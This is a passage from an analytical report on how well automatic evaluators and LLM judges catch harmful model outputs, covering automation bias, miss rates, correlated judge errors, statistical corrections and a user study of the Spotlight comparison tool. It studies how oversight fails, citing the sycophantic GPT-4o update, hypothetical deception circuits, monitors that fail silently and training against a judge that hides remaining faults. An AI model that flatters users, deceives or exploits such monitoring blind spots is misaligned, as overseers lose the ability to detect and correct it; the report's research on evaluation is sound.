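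The tests OpenAI relied on when it decided to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update lacked such a measure. The change was common enough in everyday conversations for users to notice it quickly, so a tool that compared the two versions' replies to real prompts would probably have found it. The tool might also have given OpenAI's expert testers more specific evidence for their concerns, though the company would still have had to act on it.

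## Does automated evaluation breed misplaced trust? The two views

If a comparison tool had caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and then a dozen smaller faults in later versions, OpenAI's staff would have had good reason to trust it and less reason to keep reading replies themselves. Critics of automated evaluation worry that staff may then fail to notice a fault the tool misses. Its defenders answer that people who read replies by hand also miss many faults.

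### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described this problem long before LLMs existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises their distinction between two errors that automation bias produces. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a team releases a model that gives dangerous advice because the list of differences didn't mention it. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice from the aid, as when a team retrains a model to fix rudeness that an LLM judge reported by mistake.

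The over-reliance objection is mainly about errors of omission, in which nobody notices harmful outputs. But errors of commission can also be dangerous, because the company may keep the worse model if a judge wrongly rates the new version as less safe.

Complacency is a related problem, in which people stop monitoring an aid closely because other work competes for their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found complacency in both beginners and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, as well as teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. If the same is true of model evaluation, telling users in the manual to read the outputs too will achieve little. But the review predates LLMs, and someone comparing two models usually has more time to think than a pilot watching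 instruments.

### Why trust grows faster than it should

People learn how far to trust a tool partly by noticing when it is wrong, and they rarely notice what it misses. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 replies are harmful, and an evaluator flags five of them and raises no false alarms. Of the 995 unflagged replies, 990 (99.5%) are harmless, even though the evaluator missed half of the harmful ones. A careful user who checked 50 unflagged replies at random would have a 77% chance of finding nothing harmful, and would then probably trust the evaluator more.

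False alarms are much more visible, because the user sees every one. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they often lead people to stop using an aid altogether. Toolmakers therefore have a reason to build cautious tools, which report only fairly certain findings and so miss more. Premise, the search method inside Spotlight, is cautious in this way. In the email benchmark, a user could have confirmed from the texts that most of the patterns it reported were right, but would have had no sign of the planted changes it missed.

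A short list also looks complete. In the harvest task of the user study by Hedderich and colleagues, 43% of the participants who saw the correct words still reported other differences that were only chance variation. The researchers suggest that a future interface could tell users that there are no significant differences beyond those listed. That would have been true in the harvest task, because the researchers had made sure of it, but in ordinary use nobody can know whether it is true. Premise missed a skew of 60% against 50% in the gender benchmark, and a user who had been told there was nothing else to find would have been unlikely to look for it.

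### False confidence from looking inside a model

Barez and colleagues describe the same danger in mechanistic interpretability and think it may be the field's most insidious risk. In their hypothetical example, a team examines only 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit, meaning a group of connected components that together produce deception. Such a circuit could be in the other 70%.

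A rough calculation shows how little such a report should reassure anyone. Suppose the model had a 10% chance of containing a deception circuit before the analysis. Suppose also that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team always recognises it when looking in the right place. After the team finds nothing, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07

The analysis has reduced the risk from 10% to about 7%. Someone who reads only "we found no deception circuit" will probably feel much safer than a 7% risk warrants.

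The mistake in their other example is harder to guard against because the team seems thorough. After safety training, the team examines the 1,000 SAE features that appear most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless-sounding labels can also contribute to deception, and the team never examined those. Even examining every feature would leave some doubt, because an SAE can reproduce a model's internal values without reproducing how the model computes them.

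Barez and colleagues add that these tools can fail silently. If a monitor relies on features that stop tracking a dangerous concept when users write in new slang or another language, it raises fewer alarms without reporting an error, and its operators may take this as good news.

Their remedy is to state the coverage of every analysis, including which parts of the model the team examined and with what tools. They also want teams to combine internal analysis with behavioural tests. Stating coverage is harder for output comparison, because nobody can list everything a model might do and work out what share the prompts covered. But a report can still give the prompts, the number of replies and the kinds of change the tool can detect. Readers can judge a modest claim such as "No word pattern differed between 500 stories per version, all from one prompt", but they are likely to assume far more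 was checked if the report says "The update introduced no gender bias".

### The case for relying on tools

Defenders of automated evaluation can argue that there is often more text than people can read carefully. In a pilot study with seven people, Hedderich and colleagues found that participants could carefully read about ten texts per group before feeling overwhelmed, and those texts were only about 30 words long. Spotlight's demonstrations compared 1,000 stories at a time. At 400 words per story and 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 27 hours, and few people would do that every time they reworded a prompt. In practice, people without a tool would usually read only a small sample.

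Small samples are poor at revealing rare faults. If a fault appears in a share f of the outputs, the probability that n randomly chosen outputs contain no example is

(1 − f)^n

The model that Hedderich and colleagues had told to answer as an agreeable person attributed its opinions to the reader in about 8% of its answers. For a person reading ten answers, the probability of missing this entirely is 0.92^10, or about 43%. The problem grows quickly as faults become rarer:

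| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that ten outputs contain no example | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of at least one example |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 36 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

One example may not be enough either, because a single strange answer looks like a fluke. At a rate of 8%, the chance that ten answers include two or more examples is only 19%.

People's judgement is also inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues against treating human verdicts as a gold standard, citing work in which human evaluators were more biased than the models they assessed. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test in which two people independently assessed 60 outputs of an LLM application. They agreed on 50 of them, or 83%, but most of that agreement could have come from chance. The usual correction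 is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of outputs on which the two people agreed, and p_e is the share on which luck alone would have made them agree. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two people scored 0.36, which implies chance alone would have produced about 44 agreements. An LLM judge scored 0.44 with one of them, so it agreed with that person slightly better than the other person did.

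In the same test, the automatic gate, which decided whether a new version was ready for release, scored 0.17 for agreement with one person and 0.00 with the other. Defenders of automated evaluation can fairly cite inconsistent human judgement as a reason not to treat people as infallible, but that inconsistency doesn't make an automatic verdict correct.

Perhaps the best argument for a tool such as Spotlight is that it sends people back to the texts. The pattern {You, you, believe} leads to the 41 faulty answers, and anyone can open a few and see what went wrong. A word pattern is very easy to check, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI advice, but reduce it when checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task alone.

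This ease of checking protects users against errors of commission far more than errors of omission. A user can confirm or reject a listed entry within a minute, but finding out whether the list has left something out takes as long as it did before the tool existed. The sampling calculation also favours Spotlight only for faults it can detect. The persona fault produced a pattern because the model kept using the same words. If the wording had varied each time, Spotlight might have reported nothing, while someone reading 36 answers would still have had a 95% chance of coming across the fault.

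### Is the risk really no higher than with existing methods?

Hedderich and colleagues' reply to the over-reliance objection is plausible for a single use of the tool, because a team that would otherwise have looked only at an accuracy score will learn more from a list of words. But people can still miss more faults in total if the tool replaces reading.

Suppose a tool lists 70% of faults, roughly Premise's rate on the emails, and a reader recognises every faulty text they read. If a fault appears in 8% of outputs, someone who reads ten texts misses it 43% of the time, and someone who uses only the tool misses it 30% of the time. Someone who does both misses it about 13% of the time, if the two methods fail independently. So a team that used to read ten texts is better off with the tool, and better still if it keeps reading. But a team that used to read 36 texts missed the fault only 5%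 of the time, so it becomes six times as likely to miss it if it switches to the tool alone.

Wider use can have a similar effect even when the new tool is better than earlier automatic methods. Suppose 100 teams are each about to release a model with one serious fault. Twenty teams rely on an older automatic method that misses 40% of faults, and 80 read samples and miss 20%, so together they miss 8 + 16 = 24 faults. Then a new tool appears that misses only 30%, and it is so convenient that 80 teams rely on it while 20 still read samples. The total rises to 24 + 4 = 28 missed faults, because 60 teams have switched from reading samples to a tool that misses more.

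The result depends on what the teams did before. If the 60 that switched had checked nothing, missed faults would have fallen from 72 to 28. Many small developers may well be in this position, so wider use is not bad in itself.

A team might hope to compensate for a tool's misses by adding more evaluators. This works poorly if they all miss the same things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models that judged the same true or false claims. When two models both accept a false claim, nothing alerts the user. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, the share that both accept is

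FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), both models accept only 0.5% of the false claims, and the weaker model exposes 90% of the better one's mistakes by disagreeing. At a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' written answers, both accept 2.1%, and the weaker model exposes only 57% of the mistakes.

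Pairing models from different families helped little. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal values, cross-family pairs had less correlated errors (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal values, that share rose slightly.

An evaluator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both label "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72" as true, they share an error, because the statements can't both be true. But if both models label the first statement false and the second true, their answers are consistent, and an evaluator without the right answers can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

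Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine LLM judges overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel on all three datasets. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for online shopping data, estimated that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though its panel beat every individual judge. Even when a panel is useful, a team that sees 21 judges agree will probably feel more confident than it should.

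According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one way this happens is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is especially worrying, according to the paper, because people find it harder to spot the faults of capable models and so leave more of the checking to AI. Replacing LLM judges with another kind of automatic judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, though disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this.

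Evaluators can also influence each other. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an LLM judge's verdict, even when the judge could inspect the evidence. If a team shows a judge the comparison tool's list before asking for a verdict, the two checks are no longer independent. Suppressing the influence of earlier claims has a drawback too, because some are correct and help the judge fix its mistakes.

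Hedderich and colleagues could have claimed an advantage for Spotlight here. Premise counts words without using an LLM, so it won't overlook false statements merely because an LLM would believe them. A team that already uses LLM judges may therefore gain more from Spotlight than from another judge. But evaluators that work in completely different ways still share a blind spot if they receive the same outputs, which is why both of Kempf and colleagues' tools missed the assumption about the user's gender.

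The reply also treats existing automatic methods as an acceptable standard. A tool no riskier than the automated evaluations OpenAI relied on in April 2025 could have let the same sycophantic update through. The standard should depend on how much harm a missed fault can do. Missing a sudden rise in mentions of oatmeal in stories about doctors does almost no harm, but a 30% chance of missing dangerous medical advice would be far too high for a health service, even if every competing product were worse.

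### What each view predicts

Researchers could test the two views by giving evaluators a new model version with two planted faults. The tool would list only one of them. The other might be a change that leaves the vocabulary the same, such as a change in who lies to whom in a story. Half the evaluators would use the tool and half would not, and all would have the same amount of time.

Both sides would expect the tool to help people find the listed fault, but they disagree about the unlisted one. If automation bias is strong, people with the tool will find the unlisted fault less often than people without it, because they stop looking once they have explained the list. If the tool supports reading, they will find it at least as often, because they can use the time saved on the listed fault to read the texts.

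The result could partly support both sides. Suppose people without the tool find each of the two faults 30% of the time, while people with it find the listed fault 80% of the time and the unlisted one 20% of the time. The tool then raises the average number of faults found per person from 0.6 to 1.0, but makes people worse at finding faults it does not list. Whether the tool helps overall depends on which kind of fault does more harm.

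Usage records could show how trust develops over time. If the concern about complacency is right, people will open fewer of the underlying texts after a run of accurate lists, and the decline will be steepest when they are busy. If the defenders are right, people will keep opening the texts because doing so is quick. Researchers could also measure errors of commission by putting an occasional false entry on the list and counting how many users reject it after reading the texts.

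Researchers could also vary what users see. One group could read that the list covers every significant difference, and another could read a statement of what the tool cannot detect. If a short list misleads people by looking complete, the group that reads about the tool's limits should find the unlisted fault more often. A third group could read ten texts and write down the differences before seeing the list. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. This order would at least ensure that users read some of the texts themselves.

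## How often do automatic evaluators miss harmful outputs?

How often automatic evaluators miss harmful outputs depends on the judge, the subject and even the writing style of the reply. On one set of 50 harmful replies, the best of four safety judges missed one and the worst missed 25. Misses are also easy to overlook, because developers usually report how often a judge agrees with human raters, and that figure can be very high even when the judge misses every harmful reply.

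### How an LLM judge works

To set up an LLM judge, a developer writes a prompt with instructions, the user's question, the reply to assess and the format of the verdict. Some judges compare two replies and pick the better one. Others assess one reply at a time, which is more suitable for detecting harm because the better of two replies can still be dangerous. If the judge gives a score, the developer also chooses a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more harmful replies but also flags more safe ones.

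An LLM judge's instructions define what counts as a problem. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked each judge six yes-or-no questions about every reply, including whether it was safe, whether it refused the request and whether it gave warnings. The judge also had to give a one-line reason for each answer. Some developers instead use a safety classifier, an LLM fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe.

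A judge can pass a harmful reply (a false negative) or flag a safe one (a false positive). Its false-negative rate is 100% minus its recall. A judge can also fail to give a usable verdict. In one experiment with 14 judges, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because the judges did not follow the required format. If software treats a missing verdict as a pass, harmful replies without a usable verdict are missed.

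### Why high agreement can hide zero recall

If 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, an automatic evaluator that labels every output safe is 95% accurate but misses all 50 harmful ones.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, exposes this judge. The judge passes 100% of the outputs and 95% of them are safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. Kappa is therefore

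κ = (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0

Two other possible judges show why kappa is not enough either:

| Harmful outputs flagged (of 50) | Safe outputs flagged (of 950) | Agreement | Kappa | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 25 | 95% | 0.47 | 50% |
| 40 | 100 | 89% | 0.38 | 80% |

The last judge has the lowest agreement and the second-best kappa because it raises 100 false alarms. But it misses only 10 harmful outputs, while the judge with the best kappa misses 25. A team worried about missed harm would probably prefer the last judge if it had time to read 140 flagged outputs. Kappa helps identify a judge that merely picks the most common label, but only recall shows what share of harmful outputs a judge misses.

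### Agreement, consistency and bias in 21 judges

In the spring of 2026 Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The judges had to pick the better of two answers in three benchmarks. MT-Bench uses the preferences of human experts, JudgeBench uses questions with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench pairs a good answer with a worse one. The ranges run from the worst judge to the best:

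| Benchmark | Agreement with the benchmark's labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 |

Chance agreement cannot fully explain the large gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third, but at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, well above any judge's score. Ties probably account for much of the difference, because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the human experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. The general warning still holds, but the size of the gap on MT-Bench overstates the effect of chance.

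A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. A team that chose it because it did well on questions of taste would have had one of the worst judges tested for checking facts.

Consistency was also a poor guide to quality. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability score on repeated runs, 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest position bias. Norman and colleagues showed it every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Repeated runs alone can't reveal a mistake that a judge makes every time. The older problem of judges preferring longer answers had almost disappeared, and none of the 21 judges showed more than a tiny preference for them.

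Newer models have since replaced the best of these judges, and JudgeBench scores were trending upward. Among OpenAI's models, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4. Norman and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in several models, which may have lowered their scores. But all three benchmarks test whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, so even a perfect score would not show what share of harmful outputs the judge catches.

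### Fourteen judges that rarely said no

*Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, an AICET project page hosted by the National University of Singapore, gives a much-simplified account of a study that measured missed errors. It reports that 14 LLMs recognised valid outputs more than 96% of the time but caught invalid ones less than 25% of the time. It concludes that this bias makes LLMs "unreliable for automated evaluation".

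*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a narrow task. The models wrote feedback to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs, and all 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Feedback was invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that the student had not written. Human experts also checked all the feedback from six of the models.

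Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the judges' poor recall barely affected their overall accuracy. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a judge that accepts everything. The first judge's kappa, about 0.24, is a much better indicator of how little it adds.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught considerably more of the invalid feedback than the other judges (53.5%), but it also rejected the most valid feedback (about 16%). The judges' mistakes overlapped heavily, and all 14 missed the same items in more than a quarter of the invalid feedback.

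These models are now old, and the result may not apply to harmful outputs. A judge must work out what the student's program does and what the student meant it to do to recognise bad feedback, whereas a violent threat is often obvious from its wording. Jain and colleagues are more cautious than the project page and leave other subjects to future work. Their result is most relevant to harm that looks like competent help, such as wrong medical advice, where a judge also has to know the right answer.

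### Judges that look for unsafe replies

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four open-source safety judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. The judges missed 2%, 4%, 12% and 50% of the harmful replies. Because the sample had only 50 harmful replies, the best judge's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

The researchers then had another LLM rewrite the replies in three styles while keeping their meaning. New human annotations matched the original labels almost perfectly. One style raised the first judge's false-negative rate from 2% to 12% and two other judges' rates from 12% to 36% and from 50% to 70%. The remaining judge's rate fell from 4% to 2%. The other two styles had smaller effects. So an update that changes only how a model writes can make its harmful replies harder for some judges to catch.

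How consistently evaluators judge outputs also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used six general-purpose LLMs to judge replies about violence and similar topics, and replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance. They had no correct labels, so they measured whether a judge gave the same verdict after they translated a reply into five other languages. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two sets of verdicts. On violence, most judges were fairly consistent about whether a reply was safe. On regulated advice, one judge gave matching verdicts 99% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.09, because it gave nearly everything the same verdict.

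The judges also seemed to apply different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the regulated advice as unsafe on the grounds that an LLM should not give it, while the other judges passed most of it. This is partly a disagreement about policy, which clearer instructions might settle. Until a developer settles it, "recall" has no fixed meaning for this kind of reply. Tools that compare outputs have the same problem, since the judge in Kempf and colleagues' experiment had to recognise risky financial advice.

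More recently, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested evaluators on replies to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The best combination of evaluators judged 16.4% of the hazardous replies safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as hazardous. The benchmark's designers had deliberately accepted more false alarms to reduce misses. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 replies were hazardous, the evaluators would miss about eight of them and flag about 400 replies for people to review, about 360 of them safe.

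Low miss rates are possible. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, human reviewers checked 500 replies and found that the automatic judge had missed three of the 186 unsafe ones, or less than 2%. It had also wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, apparently because of their topic. In all 43, the model had refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger.

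Some alarming findings about automatic evaluators concern false alarms more than misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges did little better than chance on replies to hostile prompts, but its human labellers saw only replies that another judge had flagged. They considered 1,437 of these 6,642 replies harmful. Nobody labelled the replies that the other judge had passed, so the study cannot show how many harmful replies that judge missed.

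Recall also depends on the mix of harms in the test. For example, a judge that catches 98% of violent replies and 50% of bad financial advice has a recall of 93% when 90 of 100 harmful replies are violent and the other 10 are bad financial advice. If an update makes the model less violent but worse at finance, so that those proportions are reversed, recall falls to 55% even though the judge hasn't changed.

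### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

An LLM judge may be especially poor at finding faults in text like its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of LLMs to favour their own responses when they act as judges. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), hiding the author's name does not remove this bias.

A judge may be right to prefer its own answer, because that answer may be better. *Breaking the Mirror* therefore used judges from several model families to separate justified preferences from unjustified ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that when a judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, more accurate models were more likely to prefer their own. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this tendency.

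That finding may be less serious than it sounds, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to misjudge. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and rates its wrong answers as better 80% of the time, it wrongly favours its own answer in 8% of all cases. A weaker model that is wrong 40% of the time and rates half of its wrong answers as better does so in 20%. The strong model is still the better judge overall, but its remaining errors are harder to uncover by asking it again.

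Judges can also overrate other models that share their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. A developer who uses last year's model to judge this year's could therefore miss improvements as well as faults.

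Agreement between two models can be weak evidence that a claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims both models accepted in their written answers were false. Half of the test claims were false, because they came in pairs of one true and one false. Harmful replies are usually much rarer than that, so the figure would be lower in ordinary use.

The problem can become much worse if developers use the same judge to improve a system and to test it. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, show this with search systems from a 2024 competition. They used an LLM evaluator to reorder each system's results, which improved the results according to human assessors. But when the same evaluator scored the reordered results, it gave twelve systems more than 0.95 out of 1, while scores based on human assessors' labels were only 0.68 to 0.72.

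Something similar could happen to a chatbot if its developer rewards replies that a safety judge passes and then reports that judge's score as evidence of safety. Training would remove the faults the judge detects and leave the others, so the judge's recall measured on older replies would no longer apply. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation, but warn that different models' training texts overlap and the bias may persist.

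### Human raters as the standard

Defenders of LLM judges object that these tests treat human labels as correct, although people also miss harmful outputs and disagree with one another. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that on subjective tasks, well-prompted LLM judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. Much of that research concerns which answer people prefer rather than whether an answer is dangerous.

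*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that trained annotators found replies to hostile prompts harder to assess than replies to ordinary prompts, and that their disagreements limit how well any automatic judge can score. Some of a judge's apparent misses may therefore be replies that a different group of people would have called safe.

A fair comparison would put a human rater through the same test as the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for software engineering. The method compares both the judge and one human rater with the remaining raters, and reports the results separately for items on which people agree strongly and items on which they don't. Applied to harmful outputs, it might show that the judge misses 16% of what the remaining raters flag and that the human rater misses 10%. Replacing that person with the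 judge would then reduce recall by six percentage points, not sixteen.

The separate groups matter because a low average miss rate could hide misses on replies that all raters consider dangerous. Those misses are unacceptable, although misses on replies that raters disagree about are tolerable.

People's errors also overlap less than those of LLM judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that, on three datasets, nine LLM judges were worth only about two independent votes, while the human raters were worth 4.0 to 5.8. Adding a second person to a check is therefore likely to reveal more new faults than adding a second LLM of similar quality.

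### What a panel of judges recovers

The estimate for the nine LLMs comes from a standard formula. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the dataset with the strongest overlap, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so no number of additional judges with the same overlap could supply a third independent vote. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

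A panel can still improve recall if its voting rule compensates for the judges' bias. The judges in the Singapore study accepted too much, so majority voting caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then rejected any item that at least four of the 14 judges considered invalid. This "minority veto" raised recall to 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. For 1,000 pieces of feedback with 75 invalid ones, the veto would catch about 23 of the invalid ones instead of 14, but would also wrongly reject about 42 valid ones.

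The veto would still let through 52 of the 75. A stricter rule could catch more, but no voting rule can catch the items that all 14 judges passed, which made up more than a quarter of the total. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of votes.

Judges can agree much more closely about whole models than about individual outputs. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges score the outputs of 32 LLMs. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual outputs had a correlation of only 0.72. A panel may therefore be good enough to choose the better of two models but still be unreliable for deciding whether a particular reply is safe to send.

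### What statistical correction recovers

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the judge's total. Let h be the share of replies that are harmful, r the judge's recall and a its false-alarm rate, the share of safe replies that it flags. The share of all replies that it flags is

f = rh + a(1 − h)

and solving for h gives

h = (f − a) / (r − a)

If a judge catches 70% of harmful replies (its recall, r), wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate, a), and flags 13% of a model's replies overall, the corrected share of harmful replies is (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 5%. This formula comes from medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. To estimate r and a, the evaluation team asks people to label a sample of replies and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts.

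The correction estimates how many replies are harmful but doesn't identify them. Of 1,000 replies, the judge in the example flags 130, of which 35 are harmful. By the formula, there should be about 50 harmful replies in all, so about 15 are among the 870 that the judge passed. That estimate is enough to decide whether to delay a release, but a filter that used the same judge to check replies before users see them would let those 15 through.

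The estimate can also be imprecise when harm is rare. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with the same error rates flagged 70% of the replies, which implies that nearly all of them were bad. About 200 human labels then gave a margin of error less than ten percentage points wide in total. If only 5% of a model's replies are harmful, labelling 100 harmful and 100 safe replies leaves a margin of about nine points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 14%. If people instead labelled 200 replies chosen at random and ignored the judge, the margin would be about three points either way.

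Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, so in large samples it shouldn't do worse than the labels alone. In this example it would reduce the number of labels needed by about 15%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses.

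A team can reduce human labelling further by reusing what it has learned about a judge. Jain and colleagues combined the verdicts of all 14 judges with human labels for five models' feedback, then estimated what share of a sixth model's feedback was valid. Their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the minority veto and 17.6 for the worst single judge. Labelling the five models' feedback took about 200 hours, but further models needed no new labels.

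Correcting a judge's results with shared error rates works only if those rates stay the same from one model to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that on biology questions, the gap between one judge's rate of accepting correct answers and its rate of accepting wrong ones was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for another. On those questions, the correction confidently ranked the two models in the wrong order.

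The same thing could happen after an update that changes a model's style. Suppose that 5% of the old version's replies are harmful and the judge catches 70% of them, while 6% of the new version's are harmful and the judge catches only 40%. With a false-alarm rate of 10% for both, the judge flags 13% of the old version's replies and 11.8% of the new version's. If the team corrects both figures using the old error rates, it estimates that only 3% of the new version's replies are harmful and wrongly concludes that the update reduced harm. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. This requires new human labels whenever an update might have changed how the judge performs.

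## Do people check what an evaluator tells them?

A harmful reply that an automatic evaluator misses does damage only if no person catches it either. If the evaluator has recall r, and people catch a share c of what it misses, the share of harmful replies that gets past both is

(1 − r)(1 − c)

An evaluator with a recall of 70% misses 30% of harmful replies. If people check nothing, all of that 30% goes undetected, and if they catch half of what the evaluator missed, 15% does. The share of misses that people catch (c) is harder to measure than recall (r), because researchers have to observe people using an aid that is sometimes wrong.

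### Spotlight's user study

Hedderich and colleagues tested whether Spotlight's word lists help people, using 50 participants from Prolific, which pays people for small online tasks. They excluded three participants because one failed a test of the instructions, one pasted in copied answers and one submitted an LLM's answer. Few of the remaining 47 were experts, and more than three quarters had never worked on improving a prompt.

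In each task, participants saw two groups of ten texts, each about 30 words long, and were asked to describe any general differences between the groups. According to the instructions, there might be none, one or several. After a practice round, every participant did two tasks, one with a hint from Spotlight and one without. The software randomised the order of the tasks and which of them came with the hint.

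One task used descriptions of a Dr. Smith and a Dr. Li that differed in the doctor's gender, and the hint was the word "her". The other used descriptions of a harvest, all generated from a single prompt about an American farmer. The researchers then changed the crops in one group to maize and beans by hand. Any other difference between the two groups of harvest texts was due to chance, so the researchers could count false findings. The person who scored the answers didn't know which participants had seen a hint.

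| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Found the gender difference | under 60% | significantly more (p < 0.05) |
| Found the crop difference | 25% | significantly more (p < 0.01) |
| Reported a false difference (harvest) | 54% | 43% |
| Time on the doctor task, mean (median) | 208 s (187 s) | 171 s (150 s) |
| Time on the harvest task, mean (median) | 301 s (190 s) | 207 s (154 s) |

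The percentages for the harvest task fit a split of 24 people without the hint and 23 with it. Six of the 24 found the crop difference unaided. For the improvement to be significant at the 1% level, at least 14 of the other 23 must have found it. The gain is large, but as many as nine people may have missed the difference even though the words "maize, beans" appeared above the texts. Hedderich and colleagues confirm that some participants struggled even with the hint.

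The fall in false findings is much less certain. Without the hint, 13 of 24 participants reported a difference that was only chance, compared with 10 of 23 who had the hint. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 39 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Even with the hint, more than four in ten participants reported a false difference, which is a concern if a word list is meant to stop people seeing patterns in noise.

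The mean time on the harvest task fell by 94 seconds but the median by only 36, so a few very slow participants account for much of the drop in the mean. Individual times varied so widely that even the 94-second drop could be due to chance.

In a survey afterwards, participants rated the tasks as significantly easier with the hint. They also reported slightly less effort and slightly more confidence in their answers, but neither change was statistically significant.

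### What a correct hint cannot measure

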